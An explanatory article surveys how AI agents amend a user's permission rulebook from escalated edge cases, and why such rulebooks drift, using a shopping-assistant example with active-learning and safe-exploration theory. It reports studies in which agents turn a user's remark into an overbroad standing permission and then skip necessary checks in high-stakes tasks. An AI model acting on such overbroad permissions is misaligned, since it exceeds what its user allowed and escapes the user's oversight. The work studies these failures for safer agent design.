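# Learning a user's constraints from escalated edge cases without drift

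## How an agent learns a user's rules by asking

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as sending emails, editing files or placing orders, by operating other software. The user normally limits what it does with a rulebook, a set of written rules in plain language or code that set out what the agent may do, what it must not do and what it must ask about. No rulebook covers everything, so the agent eventually meets an edge case, a case that the rules do not clearly settle. In many designs it then stops and asks the user about the case, which is called an escalation. The agent writes the user's answer into the rulebook as an amendment, a new or changed rule, so that it does not have to ask again.

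Designers hope that each answer improves the rulebook. But the rulebook can also drift from what the user wants, either because amendments make it match the user's wishes less closely or because those wishes change and the rulebook isn't updated.

### The loop

Suppose an assistant shops online for one user. Its rulebook starts with two rules: it may buy any item that costs up to $50, and it must ask before it takes out any subscription. The user requests a coffee grinder. The assistant finds a good one for $46, plus $9 for shipping, so the total is $55. Nothing in the rulebook settles whether the limit applies to the item or to the total. The assistant then goes through five steps:

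1. It meets a case, here the grinder.
2. It checks the case against the rulebook.
3. It finds that no rule settles the case, and escalates.
4. It turns the user's answer into an amendment.
5. It applies the amendment to later cases without asking.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents this loop as an algorithm for ConLeash, a program that stands between an agent and its tools. ConLeash reduces each action to four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does (read, write, delete and so on). It then looks for the most specific rules that cover the action. If it finds rules and they agree, it allows or blocks the action without asking the user. It asks when no rule covers the action or when the closest rules conflict. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a working instance of the loop for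 people who schedule seminar speakers.

In step 2, the agent alone judges whether a rule settles the case, and the user hears only about the cases it judges unsettled.

### One answer, three possible rules

The user replies, "yes, buy it." That settles the grinder, but it leaves the assistant a wide choice of amendments.

| Breadth | Amendment | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The assistant may buy this grinder from this shop for $46 plus $9 shipping. | It asks about shipping again on the next order. |
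| Middling | The $50 limit applies to the item's price, and shipping comes on top. | It stops asking about ordinary shipping, but it would also pay $45 to ship a $10 item. |
| Broad | Charges that a shop adds at checkout need no approval. | It accepts a protection plan at $12 a month that a shop adds to a kettle order. |

All three rules fit the answer. The user probably had something like the middle rule in mind, with a cap on shipping that nobody has mentioned yet.

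Coding agents already offer users this choice. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks to run a project's tests, it can let the user approve that one command, approve every command that begins the same way, or switch to a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews actions in the user's place. If the user approves the wider set of commands, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same code repository. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may itself propose a rule when it escalates, and OpenAI's *Rules* page advises users to review the proposal carefully before accepting it. A Codex rule can also include a written reason and examples of commands that should and should not match.

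A stored rule can be too narrow or too broad. Li and colleagues point out that if ConLeash stored only the exact decision each time, the policy would grow indefinitely and the user would face almost as many prompts as before, because an agent's actions rarely repeat exactly. A rule that is too broad silently permits things the user never considered. ConLeash therefore lets the user choose from options of increasing breadth, such as one file, its parent folder or the whole local disk. In a trial with 16 people, participants granted lasting permissions of limited scope 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in a conventional interface. This is good evidence that people will use such options, but it doesn't show whether the scope they picked matched their wishes.

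The order in which a system checks its rules can limit the damage from a broad amendment. Claude Code first checks rules that forbid an action, then rules that require a question, then rules that allow it, so a matching "ask" rule prompts the user even if a more specific "allow" rule also matches. With this order, the shopping user's rule about subscriptions would still apply after the broad amendment if the assistant recognises a monthly protection plan as a subscription.

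### What convergence means

Judging the loop requires a standard outside the rulebook. That standard is the intended rule, which consists of the verdicts the user would give on every case with full information and time to think. Each verdict is act, refuse or ask. The agent asks when the rulebook doesn't settle a case, so an unsettled case counts as "ask".

Write Rₜ(x) for the rulebook's verdict on case x after t amendments, and I(x) for the verdict of the intended rule. The gap between them is the set of cases on which they differ:

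Gapₜ = { x : Rₜ(x) ≠ I(x) }

The definition follows *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which compares a "specified" policy with a "required" one and seeks a sequence of revisions that closes the gap between them. An agent that breaks a correct rule has instead made an execution error, which revising the rule won't fix.

Some cases in the gap come up daily and others never. The disagreement rate takes this into account. It is the probability that the two verdicts differ on a case x drawn at random from the cases the agent will meet in future:

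dₜ = Pr[ Rₜ(x) ≠ I(x) ]

The same quantity is the usual measure of error in active learning theory, which studies learners that choose the examples they ask about. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) defines error this way. (In that field, "disagreement rate" instead means the share of cases on which the remaining candidate rules disagree with one another.) The loop converges if dₜ falls towards zero. This condition is weaker than an empty gap, because the assistant's rule for buying yachts can stay wrong forever if nobody asks it to buy one.

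Researchers can calculate dₜ exactly only when they wrote the intended rule themselves, as they do for simulated users. For real users, they can estimate it with a random audit, in which the user reviews a sample of the agent's decisions, including ones the agent was sure of. If the user rejects 4 of 100 sampled decisions, the agent is probably wrong in about 4% of the cases it decides. The estimate is unreliable if the user doesn't review the decisions carefully.

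### Why fewer questions do not show convergence

The number of questions is much easier to count than the disagreement rate, and users notice it. It is a poor substitute, because the disagreement rate has two parts:

dₜ = qₜ + sₜ

Here qₜ is the share of cases in which the agent asks although the user would have left the decision to it. The other part, sₜ, is the share of cases in which the agent decides wrongly without asking because it treated the case as settled. These silent errors include going ahead with a subscription without asking, even if the user would have approved it.

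Needless questions and silent errors both count toward the disagreement rate, but they can change independently. Suppose the shopping assistant asks 200 needless questions and makes 10 silent errors in its first 1,000 cases, for a disagreement rate of 21%. A year later, it asks only 20 needless questions per 1,000 cases. If it still makes 10 silent errors, the rate has dropped to 3%. If broad amendments have raised silent errors to 150, the rate is 17%. The user sees the same drop in interruptions either way.

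Research on classifiers that may decline to answer distinguishes coverage, the share of cases a system decides, from selective risk, its error on those cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports the two separately. A system can usually increase its coverage by accepting more risk. An agent that asks its user less often has increased its coverage, but its risk may have risen or fallen.

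*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with agents that served simulated users in household tasks and in online shopping, where the agent had to pick one of three products or buy nothing. After the agents had learned each user's preferences, the researchers replaced those preferences with new ones. One agent could ask questions before it acted but received no correction afterwards. It rarely asked after the change, although its choices were systematically wrong, because its notes seemed to settle every case. In the household test that followed, it succeeded in 35.7% of tasks, compared with 44.8% for an agent with no memory. In shopping, however, the same design scored 56.0%, compared with 27.0% without memory. An agent that also learned from corrections after its mistakes reached 68.8% in the household tasks and 70.3% in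 shopping.

Silent errors were earlier called "unknown unknowns". Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use the term for mistakes that a predictive model makes with high confidence, and argue that finding them takes input from outside the model. In the loop, the user provides that input, but only when the agent asks. Corrections after the fact and random audits let the user also give input on cases the agent didn't ask about.

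### Three sources of drift

A rulebook can drift because the agent generalises badly from a sound answer, because the user's answer doesn't reflect what they want, or because the user's wishes change. Any of these can lead to a purchase the user objects to, but they have different remedies.

An agent overgeneralises when it treats "yes, buy it" as permission for every charge at checkout. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) measured how readily current models do this. They gave agents 20 routine coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with a remark such as "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for later sessions. Across five models, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule. Of 599 notes graded on a five-level scale of breadth, 93% were broader than the original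 instruction, by about two levels on average.

In simulated high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in 66% to 81% of episodes when it had such a note, and in fewer than 1% when it had none. The researchers designed these tasks to bring out harm, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. They do show that the fault can arise when an agent asks a reasonable question and the user, without malice or confusion, gives a reasonable answer.

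Careful wording solves only part of the problem. Liang and colleagues distinguish overgeneralisation in writing, where a note covers more than the user's instruction did, from overgeneralisation in reading, where the agent applies a memory to situations it doesn't cover. To test reading alone, they gave agents the raw transcript of the earlier session, which adds nothing to the user's words. Two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of episodes. Similarly, a shopping assistant whose rule covers only one grinder might still conclude that its user dislikes questions about money.

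In other cases the agent records the answer correctly, but the answer itself is the problem. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent and chose "ask" for most of them. When the agent later asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. They may have changed their minds about some of these actions and approved others hastily. If the agent amended its rules after every approval, the hasty ones would become permanent. Users can also answer carefully and sincerely before they know enough to decide. *Beyond expert users* (2026), a study of shopping assistants, starts from the observation that first-time buyers rarely know which features will matter to them until they have looked at real products. Someone who has never owned a grinder may approve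 a blade model, then read more and wish they had chosen one with burrs.

A user's wishes can also change. The personalisation study by Liang, Kruk and colleagues gives the example of a user who likes Coke, prefers tea when sleepy, and some days later switches to coffee. An agent that offers Coke when the user is sleepy has overgeneralised a true statement, whereas the switch to coffee is a real change that makes a previously correct rule wrong. The study includes a proof that asking before acting cannot reveal such changes if the agent already regards every case as settled. Such an agent never asks, so its record is the same whether or not the user has changed, and its expected mistakes grow in proportion to the number of cases. If the user corrects the agent after its first mistake and it updates at once, it makes at most about one mistake per change.

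When a user's new answer contradicts an old one, the old answer may have been wrong when the user gave it, so it should never have become a rule, or it may have been right then but no longer apply, so it needs to be replaced. Both cases look the same to the agent. If it treats every contradiction as a change of mind, it will let a careless click overwrite a rule the user had thought through.

### Weighting errors by harm

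An overpriced delivery and an unwanted subscription each count as one error in the disagreement rate. Suppose one version of the shopping assistant makes 30 silent errors per 1,000 cases, each wasting $6 on shipping, for a total loss of $180. Another version makes only 3, but each is a $12-a-month subscription that runs for a year before the user notices, so the total loss is $432, more than twice as much from a tenth of the errors.

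Decision theory handles this with a loss function, which attaches a cost to each kind of mistake. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines the expected risk of a classifier as its average loss over the cases it meets, and notes that abstaining in uncertain cases can reduce it. Applied to the rulebook, the measure is

Hₜ = E[ L( I(x), Rₜ(x) ) ]

where E stands for the average over future cases and L is the cost of giving verdict Rₜ(x) when the user intended I(x). If every mismatch costs 1, Hₜ is simply the disagreement rate.

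The assistant can use the same reasoning to decide when a question is worth the interruption. If there is a 5% chance that the user would object to the $144 plan, going ahead has an expected loss of $7.20. A 5% chance of wasting $6 on shipping is an expected loss of 30 cents. If avoiding an interruption is worth about a dollar to the user, the assistant should ask about the plan and pay for the shipping without asking.

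Harm matters even more because overgeneralised permissions tend to start where little is at stake. In *The Memory Trap*, a model judge rated the stakes of each task on a ten-point scale. The median was 2 for the chores where agents picked up permissions and 9 for the tasks where they went on to apply them. The researchers chose that contrast deliberately, but ordinary use is similar because people approve small things with little scrutiny and large ones rarely come up. A rulebook can therefore match its user's decisions on nearly every purchase and still be dangerous.

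### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether the loop converges comes from several fields, and none is sufficient alone. Mathematicians have worked out when a learner runs out of questions and when the remaining rules are correct, but usually under strict assumptions about the answers. Common law, in which judges build rules case by case, offers the longest record of rules amended this way, but no one can consult an intended rule to see how far the courts strayed from it. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, provide records of rulebooks that people corrected one case at a time over years. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how carefully and consistently people answer repeated questions. Tests of language-model agents can measure disagreement directly because the experimenters know the right verdicts, but the users are often simulated. Studies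 of systems in use have real users and real consequences, but they more often record comfort, effort and the number of prompts than agreement with what the user intended.

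## Mathematical conditions under which the questions run out

The loop is easiest to analyse when the intended rule is a single number. Suppose the shopping assistant's user has an unstated spending limit, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023. The assistant should buy anything priced at or below the limit and refuse anything above it. It starts with 1,024 candidate rules, one for each possible limit, and each useful answer removes some of them. If the user approves a $200 purchase, that rules out every limit below $200. If the user refuses a $600 purchase, that rules out every limit of $600 or more. The version space is the set of candidates consistent with every answer so far, here the 400 limits from $200 to $599.

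A cautious assistant asks the user when the candidates in its version space disagree. All 400 candidates permit a purchase at $150 and forbid one at $700, so it can handle both without asking. They disagree about a purchase at $450, so it asks.

### From ten questions to a thousand

If the assistant may invent its questions, it should always ask about the middle of the remaining range. Asking "Would you pay $512?" leaves 512 candidates whether the user says yes or no, and the next question leaves 256. Because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, one candidate remains after ten questions. For a user whose limit is $300, the assistant would ask about $512, $256, $384, $320, $288, $304, $296, $300, $302 and $301. No other strategy can guarantee fewer questions, since k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ candidates.

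An agent that escalates edge cases can't choose its questions this way, because it asks only about purchases the user has requested, in the order they come up. Suppose the limit is $1,023 and the requests cost $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each approval rules out only one possible limit, starting with $0 at the first request, so the agent asks 1,023 questions before it knows the limit.

Such an order is very unlikely if prices arrive at random. Suppose n purchases have prices that come independently from the same distribution. The assistant asks about a purchase only if its price falls between the highest price the user would already have approved and the lowest the user would have refused. In other words, the i-th purchase prompts a question only if it is closer to the limit than every earlier purchase on the same side. Among the first i purchases, at most two are the closest on their side, one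 below the limit and one above. Each of the i purchases is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of a question is at most 2/i. The first purchase always prompts one, and the expected total is at most

1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + … + 2/n ≈ 2 ln n

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 purchases, 2 ln n is 13.8. The exact average depends on where the limit falls: it is 13.6 questions if half the purchases are within the limit and 12.6 if only a tenth are. The next 1,000 purchases add one or two more.

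The assistant makes no silent errors in this setting, because it decides alone only when every remaining candidate agrees, and one of those candidates is the intended rule. Needless questions therefore account for its entire disagreement rate. After 1,000 random purchases, that rate is at most about 0.2%, even if the assistant never learns the exact dollar limit. Unlike in the general case, a falling number of questions shows convergence here.

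*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of result to cases with several numerical properties. It considers a system that either answers a query itself or consults an expert. Each query is a point in a space of d dimensions, and the queries that share a correct answer fill a convex region, one with no dents or holes. For each answer, the algorithm draws the smallest convex shape around the queries to which the expert has given that answer. It consults the expert whenever a new query lands outside all the shapes, so it never answers wrongly. If queries arrive at random from a fixed distribution, the number of consultations over T queries grows no faster than (log T)ᵈ. For the worst possible sequence of queries, the combined number of consultations and wrong answers grows in proportion to T under any algorithm, because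 each new query can fall where the answer is still uncertain.

The exponent d makes this guarantee less useful for a rulebook in plain language. With T = 1,000 queries, (ln T)ᵈ is about 7 in one dimension, 48 in two, 330 in three and 2,277 in four. Ignoring constants, the bound exceeds the number of queries at four dimensions, and language models' text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. For such spaces, Réveillard and colleagues offer a variant that guesses more freely and accepts some wrong answers.

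### Learners that must be right or say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gave the cautious policy a general definition, known as KWIK. A KWIK learner faces a sequence of cases that an adversary may choose. For each case it either makes a prediction or says "I don't know", after which it observes the answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the run must be within ε of the correct output. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay within a bound, B(ε, δ), however long the run lasts. When verdicts are yes-or-no and answers are reliable, this means the learner makes no silent errors and asks a finite number of questions.

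KWIK learning is stricter than the usual standards in learning theory. In the mistake-bound model, a learner predicts on every case and is told about each error, and the theory limits only the total number of errors. In the "probably approximately correct" model, the learner studies a batch of labelled examples and must then do well on new cases from the same distribution. A KWIK learner is allowed no initial period of errors and cannot assume anything about which cases come next, which suits an agent whose actions affect the cases it will face.

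The simplest KWIK method for a finite list of candidates is the enumeration algorithm:

1. It works out the verdict of every candidate in the version space on the new case.
2. If the verdicts all agree, it gives that verdict.
3. If they differ, it says "I don't know" and observes the correct answer.
4. It deletes every candidate that gave a different answer.

Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, because the candidates disagreed on the question, and never eliminates the correct one. A list of |H| candidates therefore produces at most |H| − 1 questions. For the price limit, that maximum is 1,023, which the unlucky order reaches.

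The alternative is to memorise, asking once about every distinct case, which is the counterpart of the narrowest possible amendment. Li, Littman and Walsh compare the two methods using a bar with n regulars. One of them, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars, a memoriser has 1,024 possible groups to ask about, but enumeration needs at most 89 questions because there are only 90 ways to choose a troublemaker and a peacemaker. Enumeration needs fewer questions only because the learner already knows that the rule has this form.

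### Fewer questions in exchange for a few mistakes

Banning mistakes sometimes greatly increases the number of questions a learner must ask. Suppose the user objects to exactly one of 1,024 shops. A KWIK learner must ask about each new shop until it reaches that one, which can take 1,023 questions. A learner that is allowed mistakes can assume every shop is acceptable, and it will know the rule after one mistake.

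*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses an example of this kind to motivate a compromise in which the learner may make up to k mistakes. When it is allowed one mistake, the learner counts the candidates on each side of a case. If the smaller side has fewer than √|H| candidates, the learner goes with the majority; otherwise it asks.

For the price limit, √|H| is 32. The assistant would buy a $10 item without asking, since only the ten limits from $0 to $9 forbid it, but it would ask about a $40 item. Each question before the first mistake removes at least 32 of the 1,024 candidates, so the assistant can ask at most 32. After a mistake, fewer than 32 candidates are left, and the assistant can finish with the enumeration algorithm. The total is at most about 64 questions, and adjusting the threshold as it goes lowers this bound to √(2|H|),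 about 45. With k mistakes, the general bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

| Mistakes the user tolerates | Most questions for 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | About 45 |
| 2 | About 30 |
| 10 | 0 |

The last row describes a learner that always follows the majority. Each mistake at least halves the version space, so ten are enough.

The same problem appears in the egg-drop puzzle, where the goal is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg must try every floor from the bottom up, but someone with two can safely skip floors until the first egg breaks.

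The learner can also choose which kind of mistake to risk. For example, a purchase might show any of 20 warning signs, such as a seller without reviews or a shop that takes no returns, and the user might reject any purchase that shows a sign on a private list. There are over a million possible lists. An assistant using an algorithm by Sayedi and colleagues would refuse a purchase that shows a sign known to be on the list, and buy if every sign shown is known to be harmless. If exactly one sign is untested and the rest are harmless, it would ask. If two or more are untested and none is known to be on the list, it would refuse without asking. Its only possible mistake is therefore a needless refusal. When a refusal turns out to be a mistake, all the untested signs in that purchase must be harmless, so each mistake settles at least two signs. Each question settles one, so the number of questions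 plus twice the number of mistakes can't exceed 20.

These savings depend on feedback that an assistant may not get. In the model of Sayedi and colleagues, the learner finds out the correct answer after every case, including the ones it guessed. A shopping assistant learns that it guessed wrong only if the user notices and complains. If nobody corrects the first mistake, the assistant keeps acting on the wrong part of the version space, and the one mistake the model allows becomes a series of undetected mistakes.

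### Asking only where the surviving rules differ

When cases arrive at random, a learner can avoid mistakes with far fewer than |H| − 1 questions. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed the basic method in 1994, and learning theorists call it CAL after their initials. The learner asks about a case only if two candidates that fit all the earlier answers disagree about it. This is the same test the enumeration algorithm uses, but the analysis of CAL relies on random arrivals. Réveillard and colleagues note that, among learners that never err, CAL is known to be optimal in the number of questions, though it is generally too slow to compute. Their convex shapes are a practical approximation to it.

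CAL learns as much as a learner that asks about every case. When the surviving candidates agree, their shared verdict must be correct, so an answer from the user would remove none of them. All n cases therefore count as evidence, whether or not the user saw them. A candidate that is wrong on a share r of cases survives n random cases with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−rn). With 1,024 candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most 1,024 × e^(−rn). After 1,000 cases, there is a 99% chance that every survivor is wrong on less than 1.2% of cases.

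The learner might still ask often, because many nearly correct candidates can each be wrong about something different. The disagreement coefficient measures this effect. It is the largest ratio of D(r) to r over all r, where D(r) is the share of cases on which at least two candidates disagree, counting only candidates that differ from the intended rule on at most a share r of cases.

For the price limit, the nearly correct candidates disagree only about prices in a band around the true limit, with at most a fraction r of purchases on each side. The band therefore contains at most 2r of purchases, so the coefficient is at most 2, which is also the source of the 2 in 2 ln n. After 1,000 purchases, the general argument bounds the chance of another question at about 2.3%, which is looser than the figure from the direct calculation.

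The single unwanted shop is at the other extreme. If the user visits all 1,024 shops equally often, any two candidates differ on just two shops, or about 0.2% of cases. Yet for every shop, some pair of candidates disagrees. The coefficient is therefore 1,024 divided by 2, or 512, which makes the general bound on the number of questions useless. Rules with isolated exceptions require many questions from a learner that refuses to guess, even when almost every candidate is correct in almost all cases.

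### When one mistake can be irreparable

The results so far concern the number of mistakes, but some mistakes matter far more than others. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can cause irreparable harm. At each of T steps, the agent sees a case and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor.

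The measure of loss is regret. Here it is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, minus the logarithm of the agent's. The target is demanding: as T grows, the total regret must go to zero, not merely the average per step, while the share of steps with a question also goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve both under these conditions:

- The mentor follows one fixed policy, and the agent has a set of candidate policies that includes it.
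- The set is simple in one of two senses. It may have finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, in which case the cases may come in any order. Or it may have finite VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which the candidates can produce every combination of verdicts. The order must then be partly random: at each step the adversary picks only a distribution, and no group of cases can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, for some fixed σ.
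- The mentor's policy satisfies local generalisation. If x and x′ are two cases, taking in x the action that the mentor would take in x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant.
- The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe never falls below some fixed positive number at any step.

The algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. The agent usually follows a policy picked at random according to these weights, which keeps mistakes rare. Before acting, it also looks for a close enough earlier case in which the mentor took the same action, and asks the mentor if it finds none. This limits the harm from each mistake. The agent also asks at random times, even in familiar cases, to keep the weights accurate.

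Convergence is slow. If each case has n numerical properties within a bounded range, the number of questions over T decisions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million decisions would require about 100,000 questions with one property and about 720,000 with ten. The share of decisions that require a question tends to zero, but for a user with complicated rules it might not fall much within their lifetime.

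A separate algorithm in the same work handles the price limit when purchases arrive in any order. It divides the range of prices into small intervals, asks once in each interval it encounters, and splits an interval in two after enough purchases fall in it. With one setting of the algorithm, a million purchases lead to at most about 158,000 questions, and a billion lead to at most 28 million, or under 3%. This is consistent with the result of Réveillard and colleagues that an adversary can keep the loss high forever, because their model assigns the same loss to every wrong answer. Here, a mistake very close to the limit does almost no harm, so the agent can stop asking about it.

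Plaut and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can succeed in general. Suppose the cases are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many small sections, each with its own correct action. An answer about one section doesn't help the agent with any other. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them and is wrong about half the time.

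For example, with a million steps, 10,000 questions, 100,000 sections and L equal to 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 400,000. But the agent takes nearly half a million wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly 30%. As T grows, any algorithm whose share of questions goes to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The theorem covers a user whose exceptions keep multiplying without any pattern. It doesn't apply to a fixed price limit, because no limit allows a $60 purchase and forbids a $40 one, which gives the candidate limits a VC dimension of only 1.

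Simplicity alone isn't enough either. In another of their proofs, the mentor acts differently in one small interval, and local generalisation fails because a single wrong action there is fatal. Even though the candidates have finite VC dimension and the cases arrive at random, no algorithm can avoid catastrophe while asking less and less often. The unwanted shop poses the same problem, but a wrong guess there does much less harm.

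Local generalisation is plausible for a price but less so for an email address. Paying $301 against a limit of $300 costs the user little, while one wrong letter in an address can send a private document to a stranger. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good representation would place such cases far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to measure how far a new case is from those it has asked about. They leave open whether existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure this distance suitably. For a language-model agent, much of the difficulty of knowing when to ask would then be judging which cases are alike.

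*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the model further by letting the agent's actions determine which situations it meets next. An assistant that closes the user's bank account, for instance, can't go back and try the alternative. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and lives with the consequences of their own choices. Under similar assumptions about simplicity and local generalisation, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both go to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations.

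*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with nobody to ask, as when a user is asleep. The agent can act or do nothing. Doing nothing is always safe but teaches it nothing, while acting teaches it through results that may be arbitrarily bad. Its average loss can go to zero when it explores only near what it knows, provided that similar cases have similar results, acting is known to be beneficial in one familiar case, and cases arrive at random from a fixed distribution. If every case is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee this.

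### What the proofs assume about the user

The guarantees for learning from a user's answers assume that a correct rule is among the candidates, that the answers are right and that the user's wishes stay fixed. In the enumeration algorithm, all three matter when the learner deletes a candidate for good. One careless refusal at $250 removes the correct limit of $300. If the user later raises the limit to $700, the assistant may already have ruled out the new limit.

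The work on catastrophes allows for an imperfect mentor by changing the standard, guaranteeing only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. An agent that faithfully copies a hurried user can therefore meet the guarantee and still fail to learn the rule the user intended.

The questions can run out even when the assumptions fail. Li, Littman and Walsh require the limit on "I don't know" answers to hold even when the true rule is not among the candidates, although the predictions may then be wrong. If an assistant considers only price limits but its user mainly cares about delivery charges, it can narrow its candidates to one, stop asking, and keep making errors without flagging them.

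## Mathematical reasons why the rulebook can settle on the wrong rules

The cautious learners of the previous section ask whenever two surviving candidates disagree. An agent built on a language model usually has no list of candidates to compare. It acts as soon as its rulebook seems to settle a case, so it can be confident and wrong. The proofs' assumptions about the user can also be false, in which case the agent may settle on wrong rules or keep amending its rules without improving them.

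### Rare exceptions

Suppose a shop delivers in 200 half-hour slots a week, and the user can accept a delivery in any slot except one, when they have a call. Each approval rules out only one slot, so the assistant needs about 100 answers for an even chance of finding the call. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) proves that no way of choosing the questions avoids needing this many answers. If an exception covers a share e of cases, finding it can take about 1/e answers, even when the rule is as simple as one interval on a line.

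After the first refusal, the search becomes easy again. Even if the assistant doesn't know how long the call lasts, it can find the start and end to the minute in about two dozen questions by running two binary searches outward from the refused time.

An agent that asks only about edge cases may never get that first refusal. After 50 deliveries without a complaint, it might write a rule that any delivery time is fine, which settles every slot. The broad amendment about checkout charges has the same effect on subscriptions. Suppose 1 purchase in 200 includes a subscription, and the agent confidently accepts them all. It will never escalate one, but a random audit can include one by chance. The probability that n randomly chosen decisions include no subscription is

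(1 − 1/200)ⁿ = 0.995ⁿ

This falls to 5% at n = 598, so about 600 audits give a 95% chance of including at least one.

If the user reviews one decision in 20, those 600 audits take 12,000 purchases, about 60 of which include a subscription. The average wait is 200 audits, by which time the agent has taken out about 20 subscriptions, costing $2,880 a year at $144 each. Reviewing one decision in five would cut that average to five subscriptions, but the user would have to review decisions four times as often.

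### Answers that come only from hard cases

The cases an agent escalates are not a representative sample of the cases it handles. Learning theorists call this problem sampling bias. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which it misleads a learner permanently. In shopping terms, their example could look like this:

| Price | Share of purchases | What the user wants |
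|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 45% | Buy |
| $40 to $50 | 5% | Refuse, because these are add-ons for a game |
| $60 to $80 | 5% | Buy below $70, refuse above |
| Over $100 | 45% | Refuse |

The assistant can express only a single price limit. It asks about a few random purchases, sets a limit that fits the answers, and then always asks about the purchase closest to its current limit. Most of the starting purchases come from the two large groups, so it puts the limit at around $60. Every later question is about a purchase in the $60 to $80 group. The limit settles at $70, so the assistant buys every game add-on and is wrong on 5% of purchases. A limit of $30 would be wrong on only 2.5%, but the assistant never finds it, however many questions it asks. Ten random starting purchases would include no game add-ons 60% of the time.

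The assistant errs by judging its confidence by its favourite rule alone. In the survey *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta describes a fix, which is to keep every rule whose record is not clearly worse than the best one's. After the first few purchases, every limit between $20 and $100 is still possible. These limits give different answers for a $45 add-on, so the assistant asks about it.

An agent that can't keep track of all those rules can use importance weighting, which *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) turned into a general method. For each case, the agent sets a probability p and asks the user with that probability. If it asks, the answer counts 1/p times. The assistant might ask about every purchase near its limit and a random 1 in 20 of the others, giving the answers weights of 1 and 20 respectively.

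In 1,000 purchases, about 50 are game add-ons. The assistant asks about two or three of them, and each has a weight of 20, so together they count as roughly 50 errors against the $70 limit. The $30 limit is wrong about the 25 purchases between $60 and $70, all of which the assistant asked about. The assistant switches to the $30 limit because it has 25 errors, compared with roughly 50 for the $70 limit.

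Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with any finite list of rules and any fixed mix of cases, the weighted error of every rule approaches its true error if p, the chance of asking about a case, never falls below some positive minimum. An agent that never asks about confident cases has p = 0 for them, and no weighting can replace the missing answers. Even with a minimum of p = 1/20, their basic guarantee can require up to 2/p² = 800 times as many cases as a learner that sees every answer would need. A careless answer to a question asked with that probability also counts 20 times.

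How to use the weights is less clear when a language model writes the rules. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier doubts about the value of importance weighting in deep learning and reports consistent findings. An agent could still use the weights to score alternative versions of its rulebook against the user's stored answers, which is the comparison the theorem covers.

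Asking the user about randomly chosen cases finds rare errors slowly, however serious they are. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages. If fewer than 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer must read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss. Asking about pages the classifier is unsure of doesn't help, because the worst misses are pages it confidently labels as free of hate speech.

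Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to find pages that the classifier got wrong, and paid more when the classifier had been more confident. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% in a conventional check that sampled evenly across levels of confidence. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors people found, the classifier had been fully confident that the page was harmless. A further test suggested that many of the errors followed patterns a model could learn.

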